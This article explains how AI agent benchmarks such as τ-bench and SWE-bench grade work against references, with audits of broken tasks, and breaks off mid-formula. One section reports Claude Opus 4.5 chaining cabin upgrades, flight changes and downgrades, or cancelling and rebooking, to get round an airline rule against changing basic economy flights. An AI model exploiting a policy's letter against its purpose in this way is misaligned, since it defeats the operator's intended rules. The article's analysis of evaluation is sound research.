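# Grading AI agents against reference answers: why fixed benchmarks fail on open-ended, multi-turn tasks

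## What does it mean to grade an agent against a reference?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system, and reacting to what they return. Developers and researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method of scoring. The usual method is to compare the agent's work on each task with a reference, or gold standard, that someone wrote before any agent attempted it. The reference defines correct work, and can be the right answer, the right list of actions, the condition in which a database should end up, or a set of tests that correct code will pass. An agent's score is the share of tasks on which its work agrees with the reference.

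Grading against a reference is fast and cheap, and it applies the same standard to every agent, but it assumes that someone can specify the right result in advance. This is easy for a sum or the name of a capital city. An agent that repairs software or deals with customers can often do the job well in several ways, so comparing its result with the reference may reject good work or accept bad work. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

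### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an invented online shop and an invented airline. The agent can reach the shop's database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders only through fifteen tools, seven of which change the data. It also has a written policy that sets out what the shop allows. A second language model, called a simulated user, plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent never sees.

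In one task the simulated user is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent in the published run used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rossi began by mentioning "a couple of exchanges", and the agent looked up his user ID from his name and postcode. He then described only the keyboard he wanted, which was clicky and full size with an RGB backlight. The agent found that model out of stock and offered two near matches, one with a white backlight and one with no backlight. He chose the second. The agent read back the details, got his consent and called the exchange tool with that single item. The tool changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and recorded a price difference of $3.17 in his favour.

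The customer mentioned the thermostat only after this. The agent found a suitable one for $249.01, got the customer's confirmation again and made a second call to the exchange tool. This time the tool returned an error, because the shop exchanges items only from delivered orders and this order was no longer marked as delivered. The agent passed the case to a human colleague, and the run ended. Under the shop's policy, an agent may use the exchange tool only once per order and should first remind the customer to name every item, but this agent had not given that reminder.

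The trajectory is the full record of a run, including all messages, tool calls and returned results. The end state is the condition of the database when the agent stops. The two can disagree. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that might write that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

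The grader is whatever turns a run into a score, be it a program, a model or a person. In τ-bench it is a short program that computes

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the customer needed. In another task, for instance, the messages must include the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the sums a customer could save in two different ways. Yusuf Rossi's task has no required strings, so the database alone decides. The reference consists of one exchange with both items in it. The agent's database shows an exchange of the keyboard alone, so the score is 0, with no credit for the half that went well.

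That verdict seems fair, because the customer left without a thermostat and the agent had broken a rule it had been given. But the outcome also depended partly on chance. The instructions described a customer who wanted everything settled at once, yet the simulated user didn't mention the thermostat until the keyboard was done.

The keyboard with the white backlight was also available, and cost $24.25 less. A real customer might well have picked it, which would have made a different database the right one. The hidden instructions rule this out with the line that he would "go for no backlight" if his first choice was missing. Yao and colleagues wrote every instruction so that only one outcome was possible, and revised the wording after watching trial runs. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with an older model and inspected the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded. By their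 own account, they accepted slow, careful annotation in exchange for fast and objective grading.

The run contains all the parts of an agent benchmark: a task (here the hidden instructions and the reference), an environment where the agent acts (the database, the tools, the policy and the customer), and a grader. The model also runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

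### Labels, overlapping words, outcomes

Reference grading is much older than agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) contrasts agent benchmarks with two earlier kinds. In the first, the reference is a label. ImageNet pairs each picture with the name of what it shows, and MMLU, an exam for language models, pairs each question with the letter of the right option. The grader checks whether two labels match, which leaves little room for dispute unless the reference label is wrong.

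The second kind arose because a translation or a summary has no label. Researchers compared its wording with that of a human text instead. BLEU, a score for machine translation from 2002, rests on counts of shared word sequences. A program works out what fraction of the machine's single words also occur in the human translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Matching single words suggest that the content is there, and matching longer sequences suggest that the sentence is fluent. In its common form the score is

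BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ to p₄ are the four fractions and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. Without the penalty a system could do well by printing a few safe words. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, mainly runs the count in the other direction and measures how much of the human summary's wording turns up in the machine's. BLEU agreed well with human judges of translation, where the source sentence keeps good versions fairly close to one another.

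Conversation has no source sentence to do this. Suppose a customer wants to exchange an order and the reference reply is "The order can be exchanged". The reply "The order cannot be exchanged" shares four of its five words with the reference but has the opposite meaning. "Sure, which items would you like to swap?" shares none and is probably the best of the three. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that stores several expert-rated answers to each question. Extra references help a little, but nobody can list every good reply. Yao and colleagues note a further weakness in many older dialogue benchmarks, which tested systems on conversations collected beforehand, so the customer's next line stayed the same whatever the system had just written.

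Agent benchmarks avoided the problem of wording by grading what the agent accomplished. Two conversations can differ in every sentence and still leave an order in the same state, and a grader that checks only the database will score them the same. This was a real improvement on counting words, but it still required a single right version, now of the result instead of the reply.

### Four kinds of reference

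Graders of agents compare four sorts of thing with a reference:

- **Answer text.** The grader compares the agent's final answer with a stored string, as in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.
- **Action sequence.** The grader compares the agent's tool calls with an expected series, as in T-Eval, which scores how closely each next call matches the expected one.
- **End state.** The grader inspects what the agent has left behind, as in OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer and scripts then examine files, settings and database contents.
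- **Executable tests.** The grader runs the agent's code, as in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in Python projects and pass if the failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks.

Different kinds of reference leave an agent different amounts of freedom. An expected series of calls fixes the steps the agent must take. A stored answer allows any steps but constrains the final wording, which restricts a paragraph much more than a number. An end state or a set of tests allows any steps and any wording, as long as the resulting database or program is correct. Many benchmarks combine these kinds. The annotators of τ-bench wrote their references as lists of actions, but the grader compares the resulting databases, so an agent can look up any number of orders along the way.

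### When a score is valid

A score is supposed to tell its reader about an ability. Zhu and colleagues split the path from ability to score into two links, and each link is an "if and only if". Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. In short:

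ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ reported success.

Outcome validity requires a grader to report success if and only if the work is correct, so it can fail in two ways. A false pass occurs when the grader reports success but the work is wrong or missing. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own design allows one: an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit consent, which the policy forbids, and the final database would still match. A false fail occurs when the work is correct but the grader reports failure. If the writers of Yusuf Rossi's task had left out the clause about the backlight, an agent that correctly ordered the white-backlit keyboard for a customer who wanted it would have scored 0.

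Task validity can fail in the same two ways. An agent may complete a task through a shortcut, without having the ability being tested. For example, some τ-bench tasks contain a request the agent should refuse, so the correct end state is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing will also produce. Or an agent may have the ability but be unable to finish because a website is down or a tool it needs is broken. Zhu and colleagues count shortcuts as a source of false positives and impossible tasks as a source of false negatives. A better grader can fix a fault in outcome validity but not an impossible task.

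Simple arithmetic shows what false passes and false fails do to a published score. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, f the share of completed tasks that the grader rejects, and g the share of uncompleted tasks that it accepts. The reported score is then

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

In an invented example, an agent completes 60% of its tasks (s), and the grader fails 10% of the completed tasks (f) and passes 20% of the uncompleted ones (g). The reported score is 54% + 8% = 62%, close to the true 60%, although the grader misjudges 14 tasks in every 100, because the 6 false fails and 8 false passes nearly cancel out. Under the same grader, an agent that completes 95% of the tasks scores 86.5%, and a flawless agent would score 90%. False passes raise the scores of weak agents most, because weak agents leave more tasks uncompleted, while false fails lower the scores of strong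 agents most. A benchmark that was good enough to rank poor agents can therefore become misleading as agents improve.

### What the surveys of agent evaluation cover

Guan and colleagues at Microsoft reviewed nearly 250 sources on conversational agents from 2017 to 2025. They sorted the sources by what researchers evaluate (whether the agent completes the task, how good its replies are, what it remembers, how it plans and uses tools) and how they evaluate it (human annotation, automatic metrics, models that act as judges). Mohammadi and colleagues use the same two axes for agents in general. They add reliability and safety to what should be measured, along with companies' concerns, such as which employees' data an agent may see. They found that task completion is still the main measure, though it gives little insight into why an agent failed.

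In *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) review tests of basic abilities, benchmarks for specific applications and for generalist agents, and the software that developers use for testing. They report a shift towards more realistic and difficult tests, and towards benchmarks that are continually updated. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly, changed in this way over three versions. The first relied largely on single calls and rule-based matching, the second added tools from real organisations, and the third added multi-turn conversations in which the agent has to track a changing state. Yehudai and colleagues still found too little attention to cost, safety and robustness, and too few fine-grained grading methods.

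The trend has continued. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks cheaper to run, reviews evaluations ranging from static responses to long tasks in working software environments, including command-line work, reproducing research papers and professional office work.

Fresh tasks are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, and a live environment lets the agent find its own way through a task, but neither removes the reference. τ-bench, for example, is interactive throughout, yet its grader accepts only one final database state for each conversation.

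## Why do agent tasks rarely have one correct result?

A grader that accepts a single database state is fair only if the customer's request has a single good result. Some requests do, such as returning a water bottle for a refund to the original card, which leaves the agent nothing to decide. But if a customer asks to fly to Seattle next Monday, the time of day, cabin and payment method are still open, and several bookings might suit them equally well.

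### Acceptable outcomes and accepted outcomes

Two sets make the problem precise. Take one task, and let an outcome be everything that a grader could inspect when the run ends, meaning the end state and the agent's messages. Let A be the set of all acceptable outcomes, those that a competent and fully informed person would count as doing the job. Let G be the set of outcomes that the grader accepts. Then:

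- false fails are the outcomes in A but not in G, written A \ G;
- false passes are the outcomes in G but not in A, written G \ A.

Zhu and colleagues' definition of outcome validity requires the grader to accept every correct end state and no others (A = G). If several end states are correct but the grader accepts only one, it can fail an agent that completed the task correctly, however carefully the annotator chose the reference.

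How much this distorts a score depends on the agent as well as the grader. In these terms, the share f of completed tasks that the grader rejects is

f = P(outcome not in G | outcome in A).

If every agent takes the obvious route to the obvious result, f stays near zero even when A contains a hundred other good results, because no agent reaches them. Once an agent reaches one, f rises. A benchmark's makers can therefore test their tasks on current agents, find no unfair failures, and still reject good work from a more resourceful agent a year later.

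The makers can bring the sets together by wording the task so that only one outcome remains acceptable, which shrinks A. Or they can enlarge G, by storing more references or by replacing the reference with a condition that many outcomes meet. Enlarging G risks false passes. For example, a grader that searches for "$255" anywhere in a reply accepts more phrasings than one that requires an exact match, but it also accepts "the fare is not $255". Zhu and colleagues list negation among the things such a grader has to handle.

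### What each kind of reference tolerates

The four kinds of reference differ in which acceptable outcomes they leave outside G.

| Reference | Variation that the grader tolerates | Acceptable work that it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Any steps; sometimes extra words around the answer | The same answer in another form, such as a rounded number |
| Action sequence | Any wording; sometimes extra calls or a different order | A different set of calls that does the job |
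| End state | Any steps and any wording | A different state that serves the user equally well |
| Executable tests | Any steps, and any code that behaves as the tests demand | Correct code that departs from an assumption in the tests |

Anthropic's guide for developers gives real examples of several of these. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, a grader that expected "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, showed that an agent can fail if the task asks for a script without naming a file path but the tests look for it at a specific one. The guide also advises against checking that an agent made specific tool calls in a set order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

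Graders of the same kind can also differ in strictness. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) succeeds τ-bench and adds a telephone company to the shop and the airline. Its tasks can use five kinds of check: a database comparison, a search for required information, a check that the expected actions occurred, conditions on the final state, and plain-language statements about the conversation.

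The telephone tasks are graded only by conditions on the final state. In one of them, a customer's phone has no service because aeroplane mode is on and the SIM card needs reseating. The grader checks only whether the phone's service status is "connected" at the end. The agent can deal with the SIM card first or last, ask for any number of status checks, or have the customer restart the phone unnecessarily, and still pass. Comparing the phone's entire state with a stored copy might have failed some of these runs because of a harmless difference in settings.

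Such a condition tests only what it mentions. An agent would pass even if it restored the service but also had the customer switch on a data-saving mode for no reason. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that graders also inspect parts of the environment unrelated to the task, such as files that should not have changed.

### Where the variety comes from

Most tasks allow several routes to the same result. An airline agent can ask a customer for a reservation number or look it up in the customer's profile, and the booking ends up the same. This variation is a problem only for graders that check the agent's actions.

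Several end states may also meet the same goal. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents attack web applications. An attack can succeed in several ways, for example by putting the application out of service or by making it send requests to a forbidden server, and the grader accepts any result on a fixed list. This follows Zhu and colleagues' rule that the reference should include every state that success can produce. The rule is practical here because security experts can write the list, which nobody could do for an open-ended request like "plan my holiday".

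Users may not have made every choice a task requires when they make a request. Yao and colleagues give the example of payment. If the simulated customer's hidden instructions name no preferred payment method, the customer may choose a gift card in one trial and a credit card in the next. The final database will then differ between the trials, even though the agent served the customer properly in both. The correct end state depends on what the customer says during the conversation, so no single end state written beforehand can be right for every run.

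The quality of an outcome, such as a report, a design or an explanation, is often a matter of degree. If q(x) is the quality of an outcome x, then A is the set of outcomes with q(x) ≥ t, and someone has to choose the threshold t. According to Anthropic's guide, what counts as comprehensive or well sourced differs between a market scan, a scientific report and the checks before a company takeover, and experts may disagree about whether a given report is comprehensive. When they disagree, A has no clear boundary, and even a perfect grader would match only one expert's view of it. A threshold also hides differences among failures. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, yet both outcomes fall outside A.

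Lastly, the world can change after someone writes the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, were broken because real websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. These faults lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. The world can also change while the agent is working. In a live booking system, another customer might take the last seat between the search and the purchase. τ-bench prevents both kinds of change because the time in its airline tasks is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and only the agent's tool calls can change the data.

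### How τ-bench arrives at one outcome

Freezing the clock removes one source of variety. Yao and colleagues removed the rest by shrinking A until a single end state remained, and their scoring rule depends on there being only one.

Each task has a starting database s₀, a list of reference actions that change data, and sometimes a list of strings that the customer needs to hear. The tools are deterministic, so applying the reference actions to s₀ always produces the same reference database s*. Under the rule r = r_action × r_output, G is therefore the set of runs that end with the database s* and include every required string in the agent's messages, whatever else the agent wrote or looked up.

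One airline task shows how much the comparison covers. The simulated customer, Mia Li, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and if there are several options she wants the cheapest. She has three bags, wants no insurance and would like to pay with her two travel certificates. If she can use only one, she would prefer to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card.

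The direct flights leave at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and two of the four connections through Atlanta leave at 7 a.m., so she cannot take any of these. The other two connections leave at 6 p.m. for $158 and 7 p.m. for $152, each followed by the same $103 flight to Seattle. The totals are $261 and $255, and she prefers the lowest price, so she takes the later departure. The airline allows only one certificate per reservation, so she pays $250 with the larger certificate and $5 with the card. She is a gold member flying in economy, so all three bags are free.

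The reference is one call to the booking tool with all these details filled in. An agent that found the right flights but charged the whole $255 to the card would score 0, and so would one that recorded a bag as paid for.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a later paper on customer-service agents, defines success on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench by the same two checks, one on the database and one on the information given to the customer.

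The policy narrows the possible results for everyone, for example by allowing only payment methods already in the customer's profile. The hidden instructions then settle whatever the policy leaves open, often through a chain of fallbacks. In a shop task in τ²-bench, the customer asks when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop cannot cancel one item, he wants to cancel the entire order, with a refund to a gift card. If the shop cannot refund to a gift card, he wants to cancel nothing. Few real customers have such a complete plan, but it lets the annotator determine where each branch of the conversation should end.

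The instructions are hard to get right, even with trial runs. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent in the shop, they still traced 4 of them to typing errors or ambiguity in the instructions, which they then fixed. They also acknowledge that tuning the instructions with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo may have introduced a bias. Trial runs expose an ambiguity only if the agent encounters it, so this method is best at finding the alternative outcomes that GPT-4 Turbo tended to reach. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had reviewers look through simulated runs for tasks with too little detail, too much detail or more than one solution.

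Yao and colleagues suggest that a score of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success. It is not sufficient if G contains some bad outcomes, such as a return that the customer never explicitly approved. It is necessary if every outcome in A is also in G, so that no good outcome fails. That requires the policy and the instructions to exclude every alternative.

### What the method leaves out

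A benchmark built this way cannot contain an open-ended task. If a customer asked for "somewhere warm in March for under $600", the makers would have to add preferences until only one booking fit, which would make it a different task. Yao and colleagues describe their tasks as open-ended, and the conversations are, because the customer can raise matters in any order and in any words and the agent has to respond, but the result of each task is fixed.

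This restriction is reasonable because much of customer service is working out what the rules allow, and a refund is either due or not. Fixing the outcome also avoids human judgements, which Yao and colleagues regard as subjective and noisy. But it narrows what the benchmark measures. A high score indicates that an agent can find the one result that a set of rules and preferences determines. It does not show whether the agent has the different skill of helping someone who does not yet know what they want.

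Mia Li's task would have two correct results if the 6 p.m. flight also cost $152. Both journeys would then cost $255, and her instructions would not favour either one. A would contain two bookings, but G would contain only one, because the reference lists only the 7 p.m. departure. A good agent would present both flights and let her choose. If the simulated customer picked each flight half the time, an agent that made no mistakes would score 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the other half, and f for this task would be 50%.

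The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. If ten of them had this fault, a flawless agent's expected score would be 90%. The agent would also look erratic, since its chance of passing one such task eight times in a row would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%.

The makers could repair the task in three ways:

- They could add a preference for the later flight to the instructions. This restores a single outcome, at the price of making the request a little less like a real one.
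- They could store both bookings as references. This works as long as someone notices the tie.
- They could replace the reference with a condition, such as any economy booking to Seattle on 20 May that leaves after 11 a.m. and costs $255. This would cover ties that nobody noticed, but as written it would also accept a booking charged to the wrong card.

### The airline case

Both bookings in the flight example are clearly acceptable, so the fault lies in the reference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a harder case from November 2025, in which the company tested the model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. People can disagree about whether the agent's solution in this case belongs in A.

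In these tasks, a customer with a ticket in basic economy, the cheapest cabin, asks for a different flight. Under the airline's policy, agents cannot change the flights of a basic economy booking. They can change the flights of other bookings, as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. They can also change the cabin of any booking, including basic economy, if the customer has not yet flown any part of it and pays any difference in price. According to the answer key, the agent should refuse the request.

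Claude Opus 4.5 combined the rules. It first moved the customer from basic economy to a higher cabin, and the customer paid the difference. Because the booking was no longer basic economy, the agent could then change the flights. In some versions it then moved the customer back down to the cheaper cabin. The model wrote out the plan before acting and noted that it "would be within policy". In another variant it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this was not a modification. Anthropic describes the behaviour as apparently driven by empathy. The model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" when one simulated customer had to travel at a different time after a death in the family.

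The grader compared the result with a key that expected a refusal, and the runs failed.

On one reading, these were false fails, because every step complied with the written policy, the customer got the flight they needed, and the airline received the fare difference. Anthropic takes this view of a τ²-bench flight-booking task in its guide for developers, reporting that the run counted as a failure although the model had found "a better solution for the user". An example that Yao and colleagues use to illustrate the original benchmark's airline tasks lends some support to the cancelling variant. In it, the agent must refuse a change to a basic economy flight and then propose cancelling and rebooking. The cancellation rules allow this only in some cases, for instance within 24 hours of booking, but Yao and colleagues evidently did not regard it as cheating.

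On the other reading, the grader was right. The rule against changing basic economy flights exists to stop customers with the cheapest tickets from changing their flights, and an agent that makes the change in two steps defeats that purpose. Anthropic's system card leans toward this reading. It calls the result an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent" and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. An airline that used the agent might well agree.

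The optional last step affects how plausible each reading is. A customer who moves up to economy and stays there has paid for a more flexible ticket and used its flexibility, which is hard to call an abuse. A customer who moves back down gets a refund of any price difference under the same policy and ends up with a basic economy ticket on different flights, which is very close to the modification the policy forbids.

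Anthropic then rewrote the policy to state that it was intended to prevent any direct or indirect path to a modification. With this wording, the model stopped using the loopholes. This is evidence that the model could refuse when the policy clearly required it, but it doesn't establish which reading of the original policy was correct. The new wording leaves only the refusal in A, so A and G agree. Whether the solution belonged in A under the old wording depended on how far an agent should look past the written rules to their purpose, which the policy didn't specify.

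According to the developers' guide, a good task is one where two experts in the field would independently agree on whether a run passed. Anthropic's two documents describe this behaviour differently, so the original tasks probably don't meet that standard. A score of 0 on them depends more on which reading the annotator had in mind than on how well the agent can follow a policy.

Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section, which fixed the treatment of loopholes along with other faults in the tasks and grading. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original and 87.8% on the corrected version. This difference does not measure the effect of the loopholes alone, because the corrections covered several kinds of fault. Anthropic also made the model that gained most from the corrections. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% on the original, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5,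 but trailed it by more than ten points on the corrected version. Anthropic recommends against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how reliably they follow policy.

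## How often do tests reject correct code or accept wrong code?

Software looks easier to grade than customer service, because anyone can run a program and see what it does, whereas two people can read an airline's policy differently. But executable tests are difficult to rely on because the best-known coding benchmarks took theirs from real projects, whose developers had written them to check one particular change.

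### From a repaired bug to a graded task

SWE-bench, the first of these benchmarks, draws on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug in a project, or wants a new feature, opens an issue describing it. A developer who wants to resolve the issue submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits, usually with tests to show that the edits work. The project's maintainers review the pull request and, if they approve it, merge it into the main code.

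Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to twelve popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the new tests on the code before and after the developer's fix, and dropped the pull request if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, and produces a patch, meaning a set of edits. It never sees the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of them:

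- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed both before and after the fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The agent succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. A median of 51 tests per task check that existing behaviour still works, but 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. When Jimenez and colleagues published the benchmark, the best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

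This procedure needs very little human labour, but it guarantees only that the developer's own patch passes. Jimenez and colleagues listed it as an advantage that a model could find a solution unlike the developer's, yet the developer wrote the tests for one finished change. The tests may call a function that the developer has just invented, check the exact wording of a new warning, or cover a second bug that the same pull request fixed. They may also skip cases that the developer already knew the fix could handle. None of this harms the project, whose tests only have to work with the code that the maintainers merged, but a benchmark applies the same tests to patches that nobody had thought of.

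One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how much the tests can differ from what the issue asks for. A user noticed that a function accepted an argument called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether this was intended. The maintainers decided to phase the argument out, so their test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with a three-part message that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent would fail if it made the argument work, which is a reasonable response to the issue, or if it issued a warning in its own words.

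### SWE-bench Verified

That example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes the first large attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers rating each one. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any one of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

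The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. Because one severe rating was enough to flag a task, 61.1% is probably higher than the share whose tests most developers would call unfair. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred losing some good tasks to keeping bad ones.

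The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise is because the new set contains fewer long tasks. But scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if many of the discarded tasks were impossible.

Both ratings concerned false fails. Reviewers who noticed that wrong code could easily pass the tests could report it only in a free-text box. SWE-bench Verified therefore gave correct code a fair chance of passing, but OpenAI had done much less to ensure that wrong code would fail.

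Even the false fails were more common than the review suggested. By early 2026 the leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

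The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which require implementation details that the issue never specified. One such task concerns pyreverse, a tool in the pylint project that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which label the kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares that "a" is a string, the diagram should show that. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named "get_annotation", and the new test file imports it by that name. The issue doesn't mention the function. An agent can make pyreverse draw the right diagram, but if it puts the logic elsewhere or chooses another name, the import fails and the test file stops with an error before checking any diagram.

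Three developers reviewed this task in 2024, and none of them can have rated its tests as severely unfair, or the task would have been removed. The fault was easy to miss because the name looks like a natural part of the work when the original developer's solution is beside the tests. It becomes obvious only when someone solves the problem another way.

Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue never requested. In sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

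xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, and the function was missing it. The user's example was x⁵ ≡ 17² (mod 17), for which the function should return 0. The task description contains only this complaint. The developer's pull request, however, resolved three separate issues with the function and also extended it to moduli that aren't prime, and the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed on the other two. A narrow test dictates how the agent does the job, whereas this one required a larger job than the agent had been given.

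The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. The percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 in total.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model struggled with them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model might struggle. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362, but tasks whose tests reject correct work were most likely to be among those that agents failed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, between 5% and 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks.

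If the 82 tasks were all impossible, a flawless agent would score 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have less than three points left to gain. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had memorised solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

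Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed a newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, to prevent these faults. They assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and released 731 of the tasks publicly. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. Reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across four files.

The tasks are built in much the same way, each pairing an old version of a project with the tests that accompanied a later change. But Deng and colleagues had people rewrite the problem descriptions and add a list of requirements, based partly on what the tests check. Where the tests call new functions or classes, the task also gives their names. An agent given the pyreverse problem in this form would know to write a function called "get_annotation". Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or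 too broad.

Much like Yao and colleagues in τ-bench, Deng and colleagues narrowed the set of acceptable results to fit the grader. They acknowledge that their scores therefore measure how well a model implements a detailed specification, not how well it resolves an ambiguous request.

The extra detail did not solve the problem. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's July 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing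 any of the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify. These are the narrow tests of the earlier audit.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. OpenAI had previously called these wide tests.
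- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task description asks for a single space, but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

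The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers gave these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, a difference of nearly 40 tasks. This suggests that people and models may both notice a test that wrongly fails something more easily than a missing test. Neither figure covers the 445 tasks that the filter passed over, so the total could be higher than 249.

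OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The company had a commercial interest in the matter. It published the audit as it released a new model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in a ranking by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the ranking's other tests.

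Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve has its own product to promote, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the direction of the result agrees with OpenAI's audit, which used a different method.

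### How a broken task can be passed

The leading score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score seems at first to conflict with 30% of the tasks being broken, which should leave only 70% that work.

Let N be the number of tasks, P the number that the leading model passed, and B the number of broken ones. The model failed N − P tasks. Even if every one of those failures fell on a broken task, it must have passed at least

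B − (N − P)

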